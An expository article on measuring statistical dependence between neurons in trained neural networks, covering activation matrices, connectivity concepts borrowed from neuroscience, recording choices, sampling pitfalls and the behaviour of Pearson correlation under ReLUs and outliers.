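# Measures of statistical dependence between neurons in artificial neural networks

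## What dependence between neurons means, and what it is measured for

Artificial neural networks compute their outputs through large numbers of small components, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. A measure of statistical dependence between two neurons is a number that expresses how much knowing one neuron's value narrows down the other's, over some collection of inputs. Researchers who study trained networks compute these numbers for many pairs at once, often for every pair in a layer, hoping to learn which neurons work together, which duplicate each other and which affect others. A dependence measure gives direct evidence on some of these questions and only indirect evidence on others, which accounts for much of the subject's difficulty.

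### Units, weights and activations

In the simplest design, the feedforward network, neurons sit in layers and each neuron takes its input from the layer before. It multiplies each incoming value by the weight of that connection, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias. This sum is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result, its post-activation, to the next layer. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so a pre-activation of 1.5 stays 1.5 and a pre-activation of −4 becomes 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are good enough, and the weights and biases stay fixed after that.

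Researchers can measure dependence between any components that yield one number per input, and the word "unit" covers all of them, including neurons. In a convolutional network, a design for images, a single channel produces a map of values for each image, which researchers reduce to one number, such as its mean. In *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (2025), the signals under study may be neurons, channels, or a mixture from several layers. A unit can also be a sparse-autoencoder feature, which is a direction in the space of activations. An auxiliary network learns these directions so that few are active on any one input.

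All measures of dependence between neurons start from the same kind of table, an activation matrix. A researcher runs N inputs through the trained network and records the value of each of M units, which gives a matrix with N rows and M columns. Each column is one unit's activation vector, the list of values that the unit takes over all the inputs. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, recorded activations this way from small networks that classify handwritten digits, using images held back from training. The two hidden layers had 128 and 64 neurons, so the matrix had 192 columns, which gave 18,336 pairs to compare.

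### Dependence is wider than correlation

Two units are statistically independent when the joint distribution of their values equals the product of their separate distributions: P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y) for every value x of the first unit and y of the second. Otherwise, they are dependent. (For continuous values, densities replace probabilities.) For example, if two units are each active (above zero) on half of the inputs and are independent, both will be active on a quarter of the inputs. If both are active on 40%, they are dependent. The equality almost never holds exactly in a finite sample, so a small departure may be due to chance.

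Correlation, in its usual sense, is narrower than dependence because it measures only how closely the values of two units follow a straight line. Independent units have a correlation of zero, but dependent units can too. For example, suppose a unit U takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a unit V equals the absolute value of U, which a network can compute by adding ReLU(U) and ReLU(−U). The product of U and V is also −1, 0 or 1 equally often, so it averages zero, as U does, and the correlation is zero. But U completely determines V, and both are zero on a third of the inputs, compared with one ninth if they were independent. Measures of dependence differ mainly in which departures from independence they detect and how many samples they need to detect them reliably.

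### The inputs supply the randomness

Probability requires a source of randomness, and a trained network in ordinary use does not contain one. It is deterministic in the sense of *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), meaning that the output and every internal representation are functions of the input alone. One exception is dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero and that practitioners normally switch off after training. Another is sampling, in which a language model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. Sampling comes after the forward pass, the computation from input to output, so it does not change the activations for a given text. It does affect the text that the model takes in next, so activations recorded while a model is writing depend partly on chance.

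Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a language model's forward pass gives identical results when repeated under identical conditions, but that the results for one input can shift with the number of other inputs in the same batch. This happens because a different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects rounding. These shifts presumably matter little for dependence statistics, except where a unit hardly varies, and a researcher can avoid most of them by keeping the batch size fixed.

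Showing a deterministic network the same image a hundred times therefore yields a hundred identical rows. *Population Coding and Correlated Variability in Electrosensory Pathways* describes how neuroscientists split the correlation between two living neurons into signal correlation, which comes from their average responses to different stimuli, and noise correlation, which comes from fluctuations they share when the same stimulus is repeated. An artificial network without dropout or sampling has only signal correlation. Probability in its statistics means the chance of drawing a given input from the dataset.

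A dependence value therefore describes a network together with a dataset, and it can change with the inputs even if the weights stay the same. Songdechakraiwut and Wu demonstrate this directly on three image datasets. They trained 20 networks with each of four training recipes and fed every network the images of one class at a time, which gave ten dependence graphs per network, one for each class. A clustering algorithm then sorted the 200 graphs from each recipe into ten groups without seeing the class labels. The best method in each setting reached a purity between 0.47 and 0.64, where purity is the share of graphs that belong to the most common class in their group.

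Songdechakraiwut and Wu compare this with 0.1 for random grouping, but that baseline is too low. In a random group of 20 graphs, the most common of ten classes would have about four members, so chance gives a purity of roughly 0.2. The best results also exceed 0.2, which strongly suggests that the same weights produce recognisably different patterns of dependence for different kinds of image.

### Similar responses, wiring and influence

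A reader may want to infer functional connectivity, structural connectivity or causal influence from a dependence value. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activations of two units, whether or not a weight joins them. Structural connectivity is the weights themselves. Causal influence is the change in one unit, or in the network's output, when someone intervenes on another unit.

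An example with three units shows how these differ. Unit A is in one layer, and units B and C are in the next. B takes input from A with a weight of 2 and a bias of −2, and C does so with a weight of 3 and a bias of −5. Both apply a ReLU and have no other input. No weight joins B and C. *BEAN* (2019) notes that units within one layer typically have no direct connection. Four network inputs give A the values 0, 1, 2 and 3.

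| Input | A | B, pre-activation | B, post-activation | C, pre-activation | C, post-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

B and C are each active on half of the inputs. If they were independent, they would be active together on a quarter of the inputs, but they are active together on half. They therefore have strong functional connectivity, even though they have no structural connectivity. Setting B to zero on all four inputs leaves C unchanged at 0, 0, 1 and 4, so B has no causal influence on C. Setting A to zero makes both B and C zero.

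Now consider a second network, in which C is one layer later and takes its only input from B, with a weight of 1.5 and a bias of −2. B's values of 0, 0, 2 and 4 then give C the values 0, 0, 1 and 4. The post-activations of all three units are the same as in the first network, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two networks. But in this network, setting B to zero does silence C. To tell the networks apart, one has to look at the weights or intervene.

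Neurons can also be causally connected but statistically independent. If the first network receives only inputs 1 and 2, B and C are always zero, and a unit that never varies is independent of everything. The weights from A remain, and so does its causal influence if the intervention is large enough. Raising A from 0 to 1 leaves B at 0, but raising it to 3 brings B to 4. The pre-activations still rise together, from −2 to 0 in B and from −5 to −2 in C, so the result depends on whether the researcher records values before or after the ReLU.

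Both failures are familiar from studies of living brains. *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data* (Magrans de Abril, Yoshimoto and Doya, 2017) reviews methods for inferring connections between neurons. Its standard example of a false positive is common input, where two neurons driven by a third can look connected even though no synapse connects them. It also describes how a real synapse can go undetected, for instance because the sending neuron is inactive or because strong inhibition keeps the receiving neuron from responding.

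In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) partly addressed how much this matters in trained networks. They scored the similarity of hidden units in small, fully connected networks in four basic ways. Two "upstream" scores measured whether two units vary together across inputs, and whether they are sensitive to the same small changes in the input. Two "downstream" scores measured whether small changes in the two units shift the last layer in similar ways, and how far the effect of one unit on the loss (the error that training minimises) depends on the other. The researchers then grouped the units by each score. The two upstream groupings mostly agreed with each other, as did the two downstream groupings, but upstream and downstream groupings agreed little, which means that units with similar responses often did not have similar effects.

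The networks were simple, and the downstream scores use derivatives, which describe the effect of very small changes and may not predict the effect of removing a unit. Still, the result gives reason not to assume that units that vary together have a joint function. Wiring is not a reliable guide to function either. Lange and colleagues cite Béna and Goodman's 2021 observation that even extremely sparse connections between two parts of a network do not always keep their functions separate.

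### Uses

Researchers use dependence values in four main ways. First, they sort a layer's units into clusters with similar activation vectors, to divide the network into parts they can study separately. Second, they match units across networks. Two networks trained from different random initial weights have no common numbering of their neurons, so researchers feed both the same inputs and pair the units that respond most alike. Neither task requires a causal claim, as long as the conclusion is only about how the units respond.

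Pruning removes units from a network to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs. If two units in a layer have proportional activation vectors, one can be removed and the other's outgoing weights adjusted to compensate exactly, at least on the recorded inputs. If the two are only highly correlated, the adjustment leaves out part of the removed unit's activation, which the next layer may use. In *Artificial Structure Function Search*, Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026) compute the similarities among the units of the output layer and try to preserve that pattern while removing units from earlier layers. They report removing up to 70% of the parameters of a convolutional network and recovering its original accuracy by retraining only the output layer. The scores used to choose which earlier units to remove combine the output pattern with those units' weights and do not use their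 activation vectors, so the result is only indirect evidence that dependence between hidden units is a guide to redundancy.

Finally, dependence values can be used to compare whole networks. Each network is represented as a graph, with its units as nodes and the dependence values between them as edge weights. Songdechakraiwut and Wu used such graphs to distinguish networks trained with different recipes.

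### The debt to brain research

Most of this vocabulary, and many of the methods, come from the study of brains. *Connectivity Analysis in EEG Data*, a tutorial review, describes structural connectivity as purely physical, consisting of fibre pathways. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, define functional connectivity as statistical dependence "without any commitment to how that connection was caused". They contrast it with effective connectivity, the influence that one neural system exerts over another, which they trace to work by Gerstein and Perkel in 1969. Effective connectivity is the closest of the three to causal influence, but brain researchers usually estimate it by fitting a model to recordings. In an artificial network, a researcher can change a unit and observe the effect.

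Research on artificial networks has borrowed these ideas from neuroscience fairly directly. *Functional Network* (2022) called two hidden neurons functionally connected if their output vectors are statistically dependent. *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proposed treating a network like a brain in an fMRI experiment, where a scanner follows activity over time while a person performs a task. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) studied spiking networks, whose neurons emit discrete pulses as living neurons do. It grouped each neuron with those to which it has a statistically significant correlation. The individual correlations are weak despite being significant.

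A brain recording is a time series, but the rows of an activation matrix are usually separate inputs, and shuffling them does not change any of the ordinary dependence measures. Some methods rely on causes preceding their effects. Granger causality, for example, tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict the future of another. Such methods apply only when the rows come in a meaningful order, as successive tokens of a text do.

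In other respects, researchers who study artificial networks have an easier task than those who study brains. *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks* notes that there are fewer confounds in artificial networks. Magrans de Abril and colleagues list several difficulties of brain recording, including noisy instruments, unrecorded neurons, and the extreme labour of verifying synapses one by one. In an artificial network, every unit can be measured and every weight is known. The common-input problem remains, however, and a researcher who chooses to record one layer but not the layer that feeds it reintroduces hidden neurons.

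## Recording activations: units, inputs and samples

To build an activation matrix, a researcher chooses which number represents each unit, what counts as one row, and which inputs to run. Each choice can change the dependence values.

### Which value to record

The word "neuron" refers to more than one quantity in a transformer, the design behind current language models. Each transformer layer contains a small feedforward network that widens its input vector, applies a nonlinear function and narrows the result again. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as one component of the widened vector after the nonlinear function has been applied. In *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025) define it as one component of the hidden state, the vector that one layer passes to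 the next. By their definition, the small model Pythia-160M has 768 neurons per layer. The two papers' results are therefore about different quantities.

When a unit has a nonlinear function, researchers can record the value before or after it. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) used pre-activations to cluster the units of image classifiers. They expected that how far a value falls below zero would carry information about whether the feature a neuron detects might be present. This is plausible, but a ReLU removes that information before the next layer can use it. Pre-activations are suitable for studying what a unit's incoming weights respond to. Post-activations are better for studying redundancy because the rest of the network receives them. A ReLU also sets many values to zero and usually changes the size of a correlation.

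Many language models use the GELU instead of the ReLU. The GELU is smoother, and its output can be slightly negative. It turns a pre-activation of −1 into about −0.16 and one of −4 into almost exactly zero. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that recur in models trained from different random seeds. Most of these neurons had negative pre-activations on most tokens and strongly positive ones on a few. For such a neuron, a statistic computed on pre-activations largely reflects variation among negative values, which hardly affects later layers.

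For a sparse-autoencoder feature, a researcher can similarly record either the feature's activation, which is zero on most inputs, or the projection of the hidden state onto the feature's direction, which is almost always nonzero. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, used the projection to follow a feature's signal after the token that activated it, and found that the signal often stayed above its average.

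### Reducing a channel's map to one number

*Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut, 2025) lists the maximum, the mean and the mean of the squared values as typical ways to reduce a convolutional channel's map to a single number. Hod and colleagues used the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values. Four small maps, each with four positions, show what these reductions discard.

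| Map | Mean | L1 norm | Maximum | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 1 |

All four reductions discard location, so they cannot separate a response in the top left corner from one in the bottom right. The mean can also be the same for a strong local response and a weak response everywhere, whereas the maximum and the mean square differ. After a ReLU, the L1 norm is the mean multiplied by the number of positions, so the two give identical correlations. Before a ReLU they differ because the L1 norm discards the sign, so a channel far below zero everywhere gets the same high score as one equally far above it. This is in tension with Hod and colleagues' reason for using pre-activations.

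The alternative is to keep every position as a separate row. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) did this to compare image classifiers trained from different starting weights. Each channel supplied 55 × 55 = 3,025 values per image in the first layer and 169 in the fifth, while each fully connected unit supplied one. With separate rows, two channels score highly only if they respond at the same positions, so the measure misses relations between different positions. For example, a channel for wheels and a channel for car windows may be active in the same photographs but never at the same position, so their correlation across positions can be low or negative even though their spatial means rise together.

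Positions in activation maps of different sizes do not match one to one. Li and colleagues compared units only within the same layer. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between image models that divide pictures into different grids, so they interpolated the smaller map to the size of the larger. They also dropped tokens that do not correspond to any part of the picture.

### Tokens or whole texts

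The same choice arises for language models, with tokens in place of positions. Gurnee and colleagues correlated neurons over 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows their method with 5 million tokens, and Dravid and colleagues used about 10 million. When two models split text into tokens differently, the rows do not correspond. Dravid and colleagues solved this by splitting the text only where both models have a token boundary and averaging each neuron's activations within each piece.

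Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, worked at the level of the text. They averaged each attention head's activations over all the tokens of an answer, which left one row per question. (A head yields a vector rather than a single number, so they needed a different kind of similarity measure.)

Averaging activations over each text can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose one unit has the value 1 on opening brackets, another has the value 1 on closing brackets, and both are otherwise zero. Half of the texts contain no brackets, and in the other half each kind makes up 10% of the tokens. The units are never active on the same token, so their token-level correlation is slightly negative, about −0.05. Their averages are both 0.1 in texts with brackets and both 0 elsewhere, so their text-level correlation is 1. Token-level values suit questions about what a model computes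 at one step, and text averages suit questions about topic or style. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that activates when the previous token contains a comma and another that activates on medical text. Averaging loses most of the information in neurons like the first but preserves it for the second.

### How the mix of inputs creates dependence

Mixing different kinds of input in a dataset can by itself make two units correlated. Suppose the dataset contains two equally common classes of image. Within each class, the units are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Both have a mean of 0 in the first class and 2 in the second, so their correlation across the whole dataset is 0.5.

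Over the whole dataset, each unit's mean is 1, and each class mean differs from it by 1. The differences between the classes therefore add 1 to each unit's within-class variance of 1, for a total of 2. They also add 1 to the covariance (the average product of the two units' deviations from their means), because both units are below average in the first class and above average in the second. The covariance within the classes is 0, so the total covariance is 1. Dividing it by the variance gives a pooled correlation of (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

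The size of this effect depends on the mix of inputs. If the second class makes up a share p of the inputs, the difference between the classes adds 4p(1 − p) to both the variance and the covariance. Dravid and colleagues report that code made up 12% of the tokens in one of their samples of the Pile, and mathematics 3%. Two units whose means both rise by 2 on code would have a correlation of 0.30 in that sample. If their means rose by 2 on mathematics instead, the correlation would be 0.11, even though the units would respond just as strongly.

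Pooling can also reverse the sign of a correlation. If the two units in the example had a correlation of −0.5 within each class, their pooled correlation would be (−0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.25.

Neuroscientists make a similar separation when they compute signal and noise correlation. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* computed signal correlation by correlating two neurons' mean responses to 72 kinds of moving grating. For noise correlation, it subtracted those means from the individual trials and correlated the remainders. The same calculations with classes instead of gratings give between-class and within-class correlation.

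With only two classes, the correlation between class means is 1 or −1 whenever it is defined, because two points always lie on a straight line. The definitions in *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* avoid this by dividing both covariances by the total spread of the responses. The two parts then add up exactly or very nearly to the total correlation, and in the example they are 0.5 between classes and 0 within them. If the classes have unequal variances, the most variable class dominates the pooled remainders. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* corrects for this by rescaling each neuron's responses to mean 0 and variance 1 separately for each stimulus before pooling.

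The analogy with noise correlation holds only for the arithmetic, because in a deterministic network all the variation within a class comes from differences between its images. With finer labels, some of this variation would become between-class variation. For example, a correlation within the class "dog" may come from differences between breeds.

Whether to report the pooled or the within-class value depends on the claim. For matching or pruning units, the pooled value is appropriate if the dataset resembles the inputs on which the network will be used, because differences in activation between classes affect the next layer just as other differences do. A claim that two units detect something in common beyond the class label requires the within-class value. The choice matters most in the last layers of a classifier, where training pushes activations to vary with the label.

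Zheng and colleagues computed a separate correlation matrix for each text of 256 to 1,024 tokens, so differences between texts did not contribute to the correlations. They trained simple predictors to estimate each text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, from either its correlation matrix or its activations. In three small models, the correlation matrices accounted for 85% to 91% of the variance in perplexity, compared with about 40% for the activations. Dependence between the same units therefore varies greatly and systematically between texts. Text length may explain part of this result, since longer texts give steadier correlations and usually have lower perplexity.

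### Tokens of one text are not independent samples

Tokens from the same document are not independent samples. Those in a medical article, for example, share a topic, an author and a format, so a hundred thousand tokens provide less evidence than a hundred thousand independent samples would. Lubana, Rager and colleagues found in *Priors in Time* (2025) that a combination of the representations of the preceding 500 tokens explains up to 80% of the variance in a token's representation, although 500 vectors would explain some of it by chance. Luo and colleagues compared natural documents with sequences that joined sentences from different documents. After a feature activated, its signal faded more slowly in the natural documents, so some of the persistence comes from the document as a whole. The rate of fading varied widely between features.

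The consequences for a correlation follow from a short calculation. Suppose that a researcher records n tokens from texts of m tokens each. For each unit, let ICC (the intraclass correlation) be the share of its variance that lies between texts. If all the tokens of a text are equally related, ICC is also the correlation between the unit's values on any two of them. Now take two units that are independent of each other and rescale their values, x and y, to mean 0 and variance 1. Their sample correlation r is then approximately the average of the products x·y over all tokens:

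r ≈ (1/n) Σ xₛyₛ

Its expected value is zero. Its variance is a sum over all pairs of tokens s and t, and because the units are independent, each term splits into a factor for each unit:

Var(r) ≈ (1/n²) Σₛ Σₜ E[xₛxₜ] E[yₛyₜ]

When s and t are the same token, both factors are 1, and there are n such terms. For two different tokens of one text, the factors are ICC_x and ICC_y, and there are n(m − 1) such terms. Tokens from different texts contribute nothing. The variance is therefore

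Var(r) ≈ (1/n) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC_x × ICC_y]

If the tokens were independent, the variance would be 1/n, so the bracket is the inflation factor, and n divided by it is the effective sample size. For 200 texts of 500 tokens and an ICC of 0.3 for both units, the factor is 1 + 499 × 0.09 = 45.9, so the 100,000 tokens are equivalent to about 2,200 independent samples. The standard error of the correlation rises from 0.003 to 0.021, which puts a correlation of 0.02 less than one standard error from zero instead of more than six.

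Longer texts do not help much, because 200 texts with these ICCs give at most 200 / 0.09, or about 2,222, effective samples, however many tokens each text has. Spreading the same 100,000 tokens over 10,000 texts, with 10 tokens from each, gives a factor of 1.81 and more than 55,000 effective samples.

Because the factor contains the product of the two ICCs, it must be computed for each pair. If a topic neuron with an ICC of 0.3 is paired with a punctuation neuron with an ICC of 0.02, the factor falls to about 4. The same formula applies to spatial positions, with images in place of texts. Li and colleagues recorded 3,025 positions per image in the first layer, but these add far fewer independent samples.

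Treating all tokens of a text as equally related is only an approximation, since neighbouring tokens usually have more in common than distant ones. Brain researchers face the same problem in time series, where Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, show that dependence between successive samples biases the standard error of a correlation. The usual correction, Bartlett's method, uses the correlation at each time lag. According to *Statistical approaches to temporal and spatial autocorrelation in resting-state functional connectivity*, it is accurate only if the true correlation is zero, which the derivation above also assumes. Lubana and colleagues describe a further difficulty specific to language models, where the correlation at a given lag changes with the position in the text. Resampling whole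 texts with replacement and recomputing the correlation each time gives a standard error without any of these assumptions, if the texts are independent of each other.

### Checks on the recording

If a unit never varies, its correlation with any other unit is undefined, because the formula divides by its standard deviation, which is zero. Such units have to be removed first. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the share of tokens on which each neuron's pre-activation was above zero, which identifies units that are almost never active. With a GELU, an inactive neuron still produces tiny negative values, and a correlation computed from them may reflect little more than rounding. Rarely active units also need to meet a minimum count of activations, because two units that are each active on only the same one token in 100,000 have a correlation of 1. It is safer to count the texts in which a unit is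 active than the tokens, and to repeat the check within each class or text if the correlations are computed there.

Next, the researcher can split the data into two halves, compute all the values in each, and compare them. Each text has to go entirely into one half, because halves that contain tokens from the same text share its peculiarities and agree too well. In the example with 2,200 effective samples, the correlation of an unrelated pair should typically differ by about 0.04 between halves. The expected difference would be only 0.006 if the tokens were independent, so the researcher can also use the observed differences to check the estimate of effective sample size.

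Dravid and colleagues tested how the amount of data affects the matching of neurons across two models, where two neurons match if each is the other's most correlated partner. The set of matches became steadily more stable as the sample grew from 1,000 to 100 million tokens, and they chose 10 million as a compromise between stability and the amount of computation. They also shuffled the token positions in one model, which left only about 20 to 100 matches. This kind of shuffle is too lenient for judging the size of a single correlation, because it breaks up the texts and reduces the inflation factor to 1. Shuffling whole texts of equal length preserves the dependence between tokens in the same text.

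Agreement between halves doesn't show whether a result depends on the mix of inputs, since both halves have the same mix. The correlation of 0.5 in the two-class example would appear in each half. Testing for this dependence requires a second dataset. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons between two image models using real photographs and then generated images. The generated images yielded about 93% as many matches, and the overlap, measured as shared matches divided by all matches found with either set, was about 0.8, which implies that roughly 86% of the matches from real photographs were found again. Because their generator produced images for a fixed list of object classes in equal numbers, this comparison mainly tests the effect of image style.

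Huang and colleagues report that the trend between a summary of the connections in their graphs and reasoning performance also appears with questions from a second benchmark. A summary can stay similar across datasets even if the dependence between many individual pairs changes, so a claim about particular pairs requires comparing those pairs on both datasets. The most informative second dataset changes the suspected source of the dependence. For example, if two units are correlated on the Pile and the suspected source is its mix of prose and code, the second dataset could be prose alone.

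## Pearson correlation

Researchers commonly use Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, to compare pairs of units in an artificial neural network. It is easy to compute and familiar from other sciences, but ReLUs and occasional very large activations, both common in trained networks, strongly affect its value.

### From covariance to r

Suppose two units have values xᵢ and yᵢ on n samples, with means x̄ and ȳ. Their covariance is the average product of their deviations from those means:

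cov(x, y) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)

It is positive if the units tend to be above or below average together. Its size depends on the scale of both units, so Pearson's r divides it by their standard deviations, sₓ and s_y:

r = cov(x, y) / (sₓ s_y)

Pearson's r always lies between −1 and 1. In the three-unit example, the post-activations of B were 0, 0, 2 and 4, and those of C were 0, 0, 1 and 4. The means are 1.5 and 1.25, the variances are 2.75 and about 2.69, and the covariance is 2.625. This gives r = 0.97. The pre-activations of B and C lie exactly on a line (C equals 1.5 times B, minus 2), so their r is 1.

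Adding a constant to a unit's values, or multiplying them by a positive constant, leaves r unchanged. Multiplying by a negative constant only reverses its sign. This property is useful in ReLU networks, where multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output. This rescaling multiplies the neuron's covariances with other units by 10 but leaves its correlations with them unchanged.

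The same property makes r useful for finding redundant units. If r is 1 or −1, one unit equals a constant plus a multiple of the other on the recorded inputs. A researcher can then prune one of them as if the two were proportional, if the next layer's biases absorb the constant. For values in between, r² is the share of one unit's variance explained by a linear fit to the other, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the variance unexplained.

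### What r requires and what it detects

The population correlation ρ between two units is defined only if both units' activations have finite, nonzero variance. Real networks rarely violate the finiteness condition. For example, a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has a finite number of possible inputs, so its activations are bounded. A bigger problem in practice is that a few samples can account for almost all of a unit's variance, even when that variance is finite.

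If ρ is not zero, the two units are dependent, but the size of ρ shows only how well a straight line fits their relationship. For example, suppose a unit x has a standard normal distribution and a ReLU neuron outputs max(0, x − 2). The output depends only on x and never falls as x rises. Yet their correlation is only 0.30, because the output is zero for about 98% of samples and a straight line fits that shape badly.

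A correlation of zero implies independence only under further conditions. The best known is joint normality, which means that every weighted sum of the two units has a normal distribution. Each unit being normal separately is not enough. For example, let x be standard normal, and let y equal −x when x is between −1.54 and 1.54, and x otherwise. Both are normal and their correlation is zero (to rounding), but each determines the other. Zero correlation also implies independence if each unit takes only two values, such as active and inactive.

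The activations of trained units are often not normally distributed. A post-ReLU unit that is zero on many inputs cannot have a normal distribution, and Gurnee and colleagues found that even the pre-activations of the recurring GPT-2 neurons they studied were strongly skewed. For units like these, an r near zero rules out a linear association but not other kinds of dependence.

### Computation and sampling error

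To compute all the correlations at once, a researcher subtracts each column's mean from the activation matrix and divides the column by its standard deviation. If Z is the resulting matrix, with N rows and M columns, the full table of correlations is a single matrix product:

R = ZᵀZ / N

Computing the correlations between all pairs of M neurons over N tokens with a matrix product takes about N × M² multiplications. GPT-2 small has 36,864 feedforward neurons, which form about 680 million pairs. Over 5 million tokens, the product needs roughly 7 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, which take minutes on a modern graphics processor. The resulting correlation matrix occupies 5.4 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. One can accumulate the required sums and products batch by batch without storing the activations. Rounding errors can make this method inaccurate when a neuron's mean is much larger than its standard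 deviation, because the variance is then a small difference between two large numbers. Subtracting an approximate mean from the activations beforehand avoids the problem.

With n independent samples, the standard error of r is about 1/√n when the true correlation ρ is near zero, or about 0.03 for 1,000 samples and 0.01 for 10,000. For tokens, n should be the effective sample size. If the units are jointly normal, the standard error shrinks to about (1 − ρ²)/√n for larger correlations. Fisher's transformation, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of r, gives better confidence intervals for these larger correlations because its standard error is close to 1/√(n − 3) whatever the value of ρ. For example, an r of 0.7 from 103 samples has a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.79.

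Among many pairs, some large correlations are expected by chance. Of the 18,336 pairs in Songdechakraiwut and Wu's digit networks, about 900 would have correlations more than two standard errors from zero even if all the units were independent. The largest would typically be about four standard errors from zero, or 0.13 with 1,000 samples.

### What a ReLU does to the correlation

When pre-activations are jointly normal, one can calculate exactly how a ReLU changes their correlation. Let X and Y be two such pre-activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ. Let φ = arccos ρ, the angle whose cosine is ρ. A point drawn from a round two-dimensional normal distribution, at distance R from the centre and at angle θ, gives a pair with the right properties:

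X = R cos θ and Y = R cos(θ − φ)

Every angle θ is equally likely, R is independent of θ, and the average of R² is 2. Both values are positive only if θ lies between φ − π/2 and π/2, an arc of length π − φ. Everywhere else at least one ReLU outputs zero, so the product of the two outputs is zero as well. The average product is therefore an integral over that arc:

E[ReLU(X) ReLU(Y)] = 2 × (1/2π) ∫ cos θ cos(θ − φ) dθ

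The product of the cosines equals half of cos φ + cos(2θ − φ). Integrated over the arc, the first of these terms gives (π − φ) cos φ and the second gives sin φ. Substituting cos φ = ρ and sin φ = √(1 − ρ²) yields

E[ReLU(X) ReLU(Y)] = (1/2π) [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)]

*Kernel-Based Smoothness Analysis of Residual Networks* (2020) gives the same formula and credits it to Cho and Saul (2009). In that literature the randomness comes from a network's random initial weights, and X and Y are one neuron's pre-activations for two different inputs. *Guiding Neural Network Initialization via Marginal Likelihood Maximization* (2020) likewise reduces the problem to two jointly normal variables. The same mathematics applies to two neurons and random inputs, provided the pre-activations are jointly normal. *An Application of the Holonomic Gradient Method to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) shows that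 changing the standard deviations from 1 multiplies the average product by both of them. These factors cancel in r.

To turn the average product into a correlation, one needs the mean and variance of a single output. The mean is 1/√(2π), about 0.40. The mean square is ½, so the variance is ½ − 1/(2π), about 0.34. Subtracting the product of the means from the average product and dividing by the variance gives

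r after ReLU = [√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ) − 1] / (π − 1)

| Correlation of pre-activations | Correlation after ReLU |
|---|---|
| −1 | −0.47 |
| −0.9 | −0.45 |
| −0.5 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 |

The ReLU shrinks positive correlations a little and strong negative ones by about half. Two pre-activations with a correlation of −1 have a correlation of only −0.47 after the ReLU, which most readers would call moderate. Correlations of −0.9 and −1 become almost equal, because when one unit is active, an opposed unit outputs zero however negative its pre-activation is.

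The limit of −0.47 applies to units that are active on half of the inputs. A more general limit holds for any two units whose values are never negative. Their average product cannot fall below zero, so their covariance cannot fall below −x̄ȳ, and

r ≥ −(x̄/sₓ)(ȳ/s_y)

For two units that are each 1 on 10% of the inputs and 0 otherwise, the lowest possible correlation is −0.11, which occurs when they are never active together. Sparse units can therefore look almost uncorrelated even if one is never active when the other is. This lower limit has no effect if a unit's mean is well above its standard deviation.

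### One extreme sample can decide the result

A single extreme sample can give two independent units a high Pearson correlation, r. Suppose each unit has mean 0 and variance 1, and a researcher records 999 samples of both, then one more in which both units have the value 100. The last sample adds 10,000 to the sum of products, to which the other 999 contribute approximately nothing, and 10,000 to each unit's sum of squares, which is otherwise about 999. After a small correction for the means, r is about 9,990 / 10,989, or 0.91. Rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the sorted order, stays near 0.003 because 100 counts only as the highest of 1,000 values.

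More data reduces the problem only if the extreme sample is a one-off. If both units have the value a on a fixed share f of the samples and are otherwise independent, as before, then

r = fa² / (1 + fa²)

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. If a is 50 and the extreme value occurs on one token in 500, r is 0.83 whether it is computed on a thousand texts or a million.

An extreme value in only one of the units has the opposite effect. If two units have a correlation of 0.9 over 999 samples, and only one of them reaches 100 on the next sample, r falls to roughly 0.27.

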